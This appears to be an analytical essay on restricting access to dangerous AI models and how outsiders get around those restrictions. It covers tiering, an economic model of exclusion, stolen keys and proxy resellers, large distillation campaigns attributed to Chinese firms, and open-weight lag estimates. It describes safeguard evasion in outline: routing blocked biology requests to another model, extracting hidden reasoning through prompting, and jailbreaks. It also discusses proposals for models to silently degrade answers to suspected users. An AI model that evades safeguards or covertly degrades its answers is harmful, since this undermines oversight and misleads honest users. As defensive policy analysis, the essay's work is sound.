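An assessor places a system on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people will use it, and its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest result decides the tier:

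T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A hacking model whose capability indicates Tier 3 therefore goes into Tier 3, even if its developer calls it a teaching aid to get it into Tier 1. Autonomy can also raise a system's tier. A system that works for long periods with authority to act, or that can acquire resources and create further agents, moves towards Tier 3 even if its other scores are lower.

Toh and Jain also give a mathematical version, in which access should be as broad as possible while expected risk stays below a limit the regulator sets. Unlike the admission rule, this version has no term for benefit. It therefore allows no broader access to a model that could protect every hospital in a country than to an equally risky one that writes slightly better advertisements. A limit is easier to enforce than an estimate of benefit, and it may be the better choice if the worst outcome is catastrophic.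 But for ordinary cybercrime, it could keep out users whose work has benefits that far outweigh the risk they bring.

The scheme mostly sorts models into tiers, while fees and identity checks have to distinguish between users. Tier 3 admits vetted organisations with a legitimate need, but Toh and Jain give no detailed test for identifying them. A regulator could put a model in the right tier and still approve a front company run by the ransomware gang.

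## How do outsiders get the capability without joining?

A ransomware gang whose front company fails the checks can still try to use the model without approval. Helsley and Strange (1994) modelled this kind of choice in *Exclusion and the Private Enforcement of Property-Rights*. In their model, people can use a good legally or illegally, and a monopoly provider sets the price, the fine for illegal use and the level of monitoring.

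Suppose a season ticket to a swimming pool costs $100, the fine for climbing the fence is $500, and the guard catches one climber in ten each season. The expected fine is $50, which works as a second, lower price for the pool, so people who don't mind the risk will climb. If the guard catches three in ten, the expected fine rises to $150 and the ticket is the better deal.

In the model, exclusion is imperfect even in the best outcome for society as a whole. Suppose climbers cost a club $5,000 a year. A guard who costs $1,000 stops 80 per cent of them and saves the club $4,000. A second guard would stop half of the rest, saving only $500, so the club should put up with the remaining climbers. If climbers did $5 million of damage instead, and each guard after the first halved what was left, the club should hire ten guards.

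Helsley and Strange also find that a provider, left to itself, excludes too much. That is plausible for a swimming pool, because the owner gains if people who climb the fence start buying tickets and loses nothing if they stop swimming. But the developer of a dangerous model may exclude too little, because much of the harm caused by people who get past a weak gate falls on others.

### The cheapest route round the gate

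Someone the developer has refused can't buy a ticket at any price, but there is usually more than one way over the fence. Each route has a cost, made up of money, effort, delay and the expected penalty. An outsider will take the cheapest route that provides what they need, and will give up only if that route costs more than the capability is worth to them. A gate therefore raises an outsider's cost only to that of the cheapest remaining route:

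outsider's cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Each c is the cost of one route. Helsley and Strange do not state this rule, but it follows from their set-up if people have several illegal options instead of one.

Suppose an attack would earn a gang $200,000. The gang can rent a stolen account for $1,000, build a front company that passes the checks for $50,000, or train its own model for $5 million. Doubling the cost of training a model makes no difference. Eliminating stolen accounts raises the gang's cost from $1,000 to $50,000, but the attack is still profitable. The developer can stop the gang only by raising the cost of every route above $200,000.

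A rival AI company, by contrast, needs a model it can keep and improve, so a rented account is useful to it mainly as a source of training data. A defence that makes training data scarce might ruin the rival's plan without affecting a gang that wants one exploit.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an example of outsiders finding another route when one is blocked. In May, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude models from countries Anthropic does not serve. Some of the scientists worked on making viruses more dangerous. Claude's filters blocked the riskiest requests, so the platform's developers built a feature that sent them to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network, but the operator was back within days.

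### What each route leaks

The routes leak different parts of what gated access provides. The table is an inference from how each route works.

| Route | What the outsider gets | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| False, stolen or shared account | Computing time and outputs | Apply safeguards, watch requests, close the account |
| Resale | Computing time and outputs | The same, but without knowing who is asking |
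| Purchase through an affiliate | Computing time and outputs | The same, perhaps without knowing who owns the customer |
| A member passing on outputs | Outputs only | Expel the member |
| Distillation | A lasting copy of part of the capability | Reduce what further outputs teach |
| Theft of the weights | The whole capability | Very little, apart from going to court |

An outsider can open an account under a false name, share a real customer's account or steal a customer's API key, the code used to bill that customer. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks do not help much against a stolen key, because the customer is genuine. But the requests still go through the developer's servers, so the safeguards apply unless the stolen account belongs to a tier that relaxes them.

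People in the developer's own supply chain can also gain access. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

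Outsiders can buy access from proxy services, also known as transfer stations, which buy or steal it in bulk. These services make evasion cheaper because many customers share the cost. If a convincing disguise costs $10,000, one gang might hesitate, but a service with 1,000 customers can cover it by charging each of them $10. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests to make the distillation harder to spot.

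A reseller can also keep a copy of everything that passes through its service and sell that copy. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained models on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, ran a proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect training data. So a person who uses such a service can pass on outputs without meaning to.

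**Affiliates.** A company in a country the developer does not serve may own a subsidiary in a country the developer does serve. The subsidiary can have a real office, real staff and a valid bank card, so checks designed to catch fake customers may not stop it. In February, Anthropic stated that it did not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. To enforce such a rule, a developer must find out who owns each customer. Findley and colleagues' experiment with shell companies suggests that even banks, which have decades of practice, do this badly. MiniMax's shell company also had no obvious link to its parent.

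Members can pass outputs to outsiders, as when an approved user emails an exploit to a friend. This leaks one output at a time and doesn't let the friend query the model, so it matters most when one output is enough to do damage.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole capability and is as free of the developer's control as a user of an open-weight model. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked early, but a much larger model needs expensive hardware to run, and its owner has good reason to guard the file. Theft is unlikely to be the cheapest route for most criminals, though a state may find it worthwhile.

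### The distillation record

The best-documented leaks involve distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Export controls have left Chinese AI developers with a large and growing shortage of computing power, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the US think tank CNAS. Distillation can save them some of the computing they would otherwise need. It is also a standard and legitimate technique that developers often use to make smaller versions of their own models. The American companies object to covert, large-scale copying without permission.

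On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic based the accusations on network addresses, account records and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It found DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. It also detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

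None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. That month, OpenAI similarly told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions (Just Security describes both companies' disclosures).

A larger campaign followed in spring. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused people linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, of having more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. They allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could send. No single account would have looked suspicious, so Anthropic had to find the links between them.

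Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation was common across the industry. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time.

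Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives recent counts for five. Those counts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column shows a rough daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
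| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two are MiniMax and SenseTime, for which the report describes methods but gives no new counts. Alibaba's figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding them would double-count.

The companies operated in different ways. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day with Claude and, according to Anthropic, helped to train three versions of Qwen. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data. Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day.

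One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of camera footage of a particular person. The request went to Claude, so the user got past Anthropic's ban on users in China without trying to, and probably without knowing it.

On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made the accusations official. The three US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

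A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day and said that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, in some cases on large numbers of Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In its reply, the ministry defended distillation in general but did not address the evidence about fraudulent accounts.

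### How well do the accusations hold up?

The advisory has some problems with dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both came out too late to be sources in the stated period or to help train the original R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025. The agencies may have given the wrong end date or meant later updates of R1 and V3.

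The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download, so distilling it did not require getting past any gate. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of taking a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's account of the campaign mentions only Opus, a less capable line of models. These errors and mismatches are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

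The two sets of accusations also name different companies. The agencies name StepFun, which is not among Anthropic's seven, and omit Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are. The lists are compatible, since the agencies looked at several American developers and Anthropic looked only at its own service.

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified its counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an interactive report by another US think tank, describes them as allegations by a provider. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has long supported export controls against China, so it has an interest in the accusations. But it also has the records, and inventing a story about failing to stop 25,000 fake accounts would be awkward for it. Its broad claim that there were large, coordinated campaigns seems likely to be right. It is harder for an outsider to judge which companies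 were responsible, because different organisations often share proxy networks. For example, some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Even an accurate count of exchanges would be a poor measure of how much capability leaked, because an exchange could be anything from a ten-word answer to a complete program. Many exchanges were not training examples. Zhipu used Claude mainly to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research infrastructure. That help may have been valuable, but it is closer to using Claude without permission than to copying its capabilities.

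Benchmark scores cannot separate a company's own engineering from what it gained by distillation, as SCSP notes. On SCSP's index, which combines more than 50 tests, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the catching up happened before the distillation they describe, or just as it began. But earlier distillation might have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown more without the later campaigns.

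### What distillation transfers

Outsiders can copy some of a model's capability by training another model on its outputs. The copying model is called the student and the original the teacher. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry body's brief, what the student learns depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs it gets and how much computing power is available to train it.

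How much capability outsiders can copy from a model also depends on which of its outputs they see. A model such as Claude writes out its reasoning before answering, sometimes over many pages, but the developer may show users only a summary. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The first scored 80.4 per cent and the second 71.8 per cent, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, published by a Chinese financial news site.

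On that test, training on full reasoning raised the student's score by 8.6 points more than training on summaries did. The overall benefit of distillation is unknown without the student's score before training. If the student started at 70 per cent, the summaries taught it almost nothing, so hiding the reasoning works very well. If it started at 40 per cent, the summaries alone gave it most of the benefit.

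OpenAI ran a similar comparison with student models that began from the same base model. Students trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries and final answers, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. This is more relevant to misuse because it suggests that some of a model's security skill can pass to a student.

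Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a student model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the outputs it trains on contain little about either subject. A general gain in reasoning helps with nearly everything. If that is right, a developer cannot protect a dangerous capability just by blocking requests about it, because answers about ordinary programming may pass on part of it.

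Blocking those requests still seems to make a difference. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, which has strong cybersecurity filters, and gave up because the filters made the results too poor. Anthropic has also seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which the public cannot use. This fits the idea that distillers choose easier targets when access is most restricted, though some may still want to distil Mythos.

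Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that distillation is dangerous because the student model gets the skills without the safeguards. This is almost true by definition for filters and account monitoring, which run on the developer's servers, so training on outputs can't copy them. Refusals, however, are outputs, and a student trained on thousands of them might well learn to refuse. But whoever trains the student chooses the examples and can leave the refusals out.

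In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. By September it was saying that the safeguards do not transfer, but it gave no test results. The owner of a distilled model can add new safeguards, so the danger depends partly on what the owner does. If the owner releases an open-weight model, downloading it for free may become the cheapest way for everyone else to get the capability.

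### Making the routes more expensive

The most obvious defence is to close accounts. By November 2026, OpenAI was banning thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of linked accounts a week, according to 新智元. Whether this deters anyone depends on how much they can use an account before it is closed. Accounts in the spring campaign against Claude averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. If a replacement account cost $20, an invented but plausible figure, bans added less than two cents to the cost of each exchange.

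Faster bans raise the cost per exchange much more. Anthropic closed some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack. At 26 exchanges a day, an account would complete about two before a ban that fast, at roughly $10 per exchange. The attacker could send requests faster, but would then be easier to notice. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, which used more than 3,500 accounts, each account averaged over 800 exchanges a day. At that rate, an account would complete about 70 exchanges in two hours, at nearly 30 cents per exchange.

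Closing accounts one at a time also leaves the rest of a network running. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace a whole network to the organisation behind it before acting, and can demand proof of identity from the holders of accounts that look suspicious.

### Hiding the reasoning

A second defence makes each output less useful for training. Anthropic and OpenAI both summarise their models' reasoning and hide the full version, but outsiders have found ways to get the models to output it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July, that extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating the model through its normal interface. The operators did not break any encryption or get into a database.

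Both companies now stop many customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation and then continuing it with the hidden reasoning intact. They also use classifiers, programs that look for signs of extraction. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that such measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

A reduction of 90 to 99 per cent is large, but if it applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain. The upper figure is close to the 16 million that Anthropic described as industrial-scale in February. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects. The last million exchanges may also teach a student model far less than the first, so removing 90 per cent of the data may reduce the model's capability by less than 90 per cent.

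OpenAI reports an even bigger improvement. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. An average of 0.2 per cent could mean that every method works once in 500 attempts, which would make extraction slow and expensive, or that one method in 500 works every time, in which case an attacker only has to find it. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 different requests on Claude. Most failed, but it used the methods that worked to launch a larger campaign.

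Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but O'Shei thinks it is a mistake because honest users pay for the reasoning and need to see it. Someone who leaves an AI agent to reorganise a company's database can sometimes tell from its reasoning, before it deletes anything, that it has misunderstood the task. With only a summary, they may not find out until after the deletion.

### What honest users pay

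Anthropic's newer measures also burden legitimate users. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* lists three burdens: some developers had to rewrite software that worked with Claude, the classifiers block a small share of harmless requests, and on 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests, provided that the safeguard responsible is wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers. But a company that sends 50,000 honest requests a day could have up to 50 of them blocked at that error rate, and would pay for those too. Researchers who study how models reason are probably wrongly blocked more often than people who want help with a spreadsheet, because their requests look more like distillation.

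The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Attackers who are refused know to try something else, whereas slightly wrong answers may go unnoticed and spoil the model they are training. But altered answers could also spoil the work of an honest customer suspected by mistake, who would not know there was a decision to appeal. The agencies report that the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. Hidden changes might therefore fool honest customers, such as a hospital's programmer, more often than professional distillers.

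*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it passed requests that looked like distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user. But for some requests about building advanced AI models, it planned to make the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to Willison (2026). The backlash from customers was so strong that Anthropic soon switched to a visible downgrade for those requests too, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

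Anthropic warned that visible safeguards might be easier to get round and might cause more false alarms while it adjusted them (WinBuzzer, 2026). Fable's filters were so sensitive in its first days that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to the Understanding AI article.

### When one developer defends and another doesn't

After Zhipu gave up on Fable, it continued distilling from the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees chose these models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Fable's defences had made distillation only as hard for Zhipu as it was with the next best model.

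Distillers pay for access unless they use stolen cards, so each developer has less incentive to block them. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing them, on trillions of tokens of traffic. If the distillers go to a competitor instead, the competitor gains the sales and the distillers still build their model.

The US agencies want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they know about suspicious activity, so that a network banned by one company cannot carry on through another. Sharing would make several routes harder to use. It would also spread mistakes, because a customer whom one company wrongly identifies as a distiller could lose access to every leading model on the same day.

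## How much misuse does exclusion prevent, and for how long?

Some outsiders will get past any gate, so the misuse a gate prevents depends partly on how long they need the model. A person who wants one piece of code can get it within an hour. Someone learning to break into networks may need help for weeks, and a gang running an automated fraud needs the model every day. A developer can cut off computing time at any moment but can't take back an answer. Exclusion should therefore be weakest against the person who wants the code and strongest against the fraud gang. This prediction is an inference from the definitions of rivalry and excludability, and the cases developers have published allow only a rough test of it.

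### One answer, weeks of help or a daily service

When one answer is enough, a gate has to stop almost everyone. Suppose ten people a month ask a model for code that exploits a flaw in a popular web server. The safeguards stop each attempt with a probability of 80 per cent, and anyone who gets the code posts it on a forum. The chance that the code has leaked after n attempts is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

The chance of a leak is 89 per cent within one month and 99 per cent within two. Safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attempts do far better, but they still leave about a 45 per cent chance of a leak within six months.

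The leak matters less if people can protect themselves afterwards. Once everyone has installed a fix for the web server, the code is useless, so a gate that delays the leak by three months may give defenders enough time. Protecting a whole population against a new virus takes much longer, so a gate on help with making such a virus would have to last much longer.

A misuser who needs weeks of help from a model gives its developer many chances to notice. Suppose a novice hacker needs 20 useful sessions, and each session has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a ban before it achieves anything. The chance of completing all 20 on one account is about 1 per cent. But a hacker who can open a new account after each ban, and carry on from the same point, will finish after five bans on average. Those bans add about 50 minutes in total if replacing an account takes ten minutes, and five months if it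 takes a month.

If the fraud gang earns $1,000 a day and pays $5,000 for each replacement account, it makes a profit only if its accounts last more than five days on average. The developer can therefore miss the first two days of fraud on each account and still put the gang out of business.

But the gang can also move its whole operation to another model. Writing convincing messages to fraud victims takes much less skill than finding new software flaws, so many models are good enough. Exclusion should work best against misuse that continuously relies on an ability no ungated model has.

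### What developers have caught

The criminals who attacked other organisations with a stolen Anthropic API key needed continuous service, and they had it for about three weeks. In the example above, a gang needs only five days to make a net gain. Anthropic could cut off the key at any time, but it had to find the misuse first.

The covert platform for life scientists sold something closer to weeks of help. Its operator returned within days of Anthropic's ban, so the ban did little to disrupt the platform. The effect of OpenAI's bans on state-linked hackers is harder to judge without knowing what they did next.

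These hackers used generally available models, well before OpenAI created its cybersecurity tiers, and the life scientists ran into Claude's ordinary filters. Only the contractors gained access to a more restricted model, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic learned of them from a tip.

None of these cases involves someone who asked for a single exploit and never came back. Such people may be rare, or developers may seldom catch them, and we can't tell which from threat reports. A developer that describes 100 cases might have caught every case of misuse or only 1% of them.

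A developer might be able to estimate how many misusers it has missed by comparing two independent ways of detecting them. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a filter on requests finds 40 misusers, a check on payment records finds 50, and 20 people appear on both lists. The payment check caught half of the filter's 40, so it probably catches about half of all misusers, which puts the total at about 100. The developer has found 70 of them and missed about 30. The estimate will be too low if the most careful misusers avoid both methods, which seems likely.

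Outside testers could also open accounts under false pretences and see how many the developer catches, much as researchers tested 38 DNA suppliers by ordering dangerous DNA from them. That would measure detection directly, at least for the disguises the testers thought of.

Even a complete count of misusers would not show how much harm the gate prevented. A banned user may have given up, switched to another model, or never been capable of a serious attack. Developers also choose which cases to publish and have reason to prefer those in which their monitoring worked.

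Tests of safeguards give firmer numbers, but only on how often a model refuses forbidden requests. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, someone who tried ten jailbreaks would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer from Astra, compared with more than 99 per cent from Sol. Attempts are not really independent, and filters outside the model may catch some that the model misses. Still, even with Astra's much higher refusal rate, a persistent person has a fair chance of getting an answer.

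Failed attempts also give the developer evidence about the user. For accounts it judges higher risk, OpenAI sets the model to refuse a wider range of requests and includes more context in its monitoring. This should do more to stop a novice who needs 20 sessions than an expert who needs one.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Restricting access to an ability loses most of its value once attackers can download a model with the same ability. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag between frontier and leading open-weight models' cyber abilities at four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

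AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, some for novices and others for experts with ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months.

The other was a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with a newer Claude model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

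In October, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the lag in cyber ability at a similar six to seven months, based on Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. It is not clear that the lag is still shrinking. AISI's estimate fell between 2025 and July 2026, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, and the two groups use different tests. In general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, up from the three months it reported in October 2025. Distillation may help keep these gaps small.

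An average lag may not apply to a sudden jump in ability. AISI saw such a jump in April, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did far better than earlier models. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July estimate whether open-weight models would make the same jump. The table shows how soon other models with comparable cyber ability followed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April.

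| Model | Time after Mythos Preview | Main obstacle to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a rival hosted model | Under a month | Safeguards and access tiers |
| Claude Fable 5, for the public | About two months | Safeguards |
| GLM-5.3, open weights | Just over five months at most | Very little |

GPT-5.5 was not quite as good as Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. But GPT-5.5 shows how little time a developer may gain by restricting a model to a list of partners if a rival has a nearly equivalent model. Anthropic itself opened this class of ability to the public in June with Fable 5 (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). After that, exclusion depended mostly on safeguards and much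 less on the membership list.

Anyone willing to download GLM-5.3 could avoid even those safeguards. The five months in the table run to 17 September, when CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, like Mythos Preview, can build a complete, working exploit without human help. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the technique and the task. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

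Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other evaluators also rated GLM-5.3 highly. In tests by Irregular, a security research firm, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. Epoch's estimate also suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up, since six or seven months before mid-September is February or March, before Mythos Preview came out. Five months is therefore a reasonable estimate for the ability to build exploits, and perhaps a little short for everything Mythos Preview could do.

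In early June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. The first open-weight model of this class appeared less than four months later.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run, which matters most for continuous misuse, where the model is needed every day. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is less capable at hacking, but it may be good enough for a fraud gang. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a task, nobody can cut off the user by closing an account, so continuous misuse may change from the easiest kind to stop to one of the hardest.

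### The next gap

By the time GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, the strongest closed models had advanced further. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, to paying customers in September. AISI then tested it and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, which contained a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had no planted weakness and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

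GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the median cost of success at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect the models' behaviour in public use, because AISI switched off their cyber safeguards for these tests. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. The tests show how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, but do not measure how well they prevent it. An ordinary customer would face many more refusals than AISI did, and an approved member whose safeguards OpenAI has relaxed would face fewer than an ordinary customer.

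If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an ungated equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. This date range extrapolates from past lags and could easily be too early or too late. Still, it suggests that a gate gives defenders a series of short head starts, each against a more capable class of attack, and that they have to use each one before the next begins.

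### What happened when the lead ran out

The release of GLM-5.3 gives some idea of what might have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of extra harm.

A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, followed. Some people called it Black October. The Wall Street Journal reported that cyberattack response teams were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument, but nervously. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a long and expensive change in how companies maintain software.

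A rise in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence, because a disclosure often means a defender found the flaw first. Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, called that overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different organisations, because Hugging Face has plenty of people who can set up a model to defend it at short notice and most hospitals don't.

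A fairly quiet September also doesn't show that Anthropic's gate was unnecessary. By then, defenders had spent five months fixing flaws they would not have had time to fix in April. If attackers need several months to learn how to use a new model, the worst effects of GLM-5.3 might not have appeared yet. Lambert's comparison can rule out an immediate collapse, but it provides much less evidence about how many ordinary attacks the delay prevented.

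### What defenders did with the time

Delaying misuse helps only if defenders use the extra time. Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May, but Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed. Some partners worked quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

Anthropic published more detail about the open-source projects it scanned itself. The counts below are for flaws of high or critical severity as of the same date.

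| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Anthropic passed on some of the flaws without a full review, at the maintainers' request. Maintainers had fixed about 14 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Across all severities, the share was lower, at 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (about 6 per cent), according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

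Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were recent, and under its disclosure policy Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public. It had probably also missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But many maintainers are volunteers already short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

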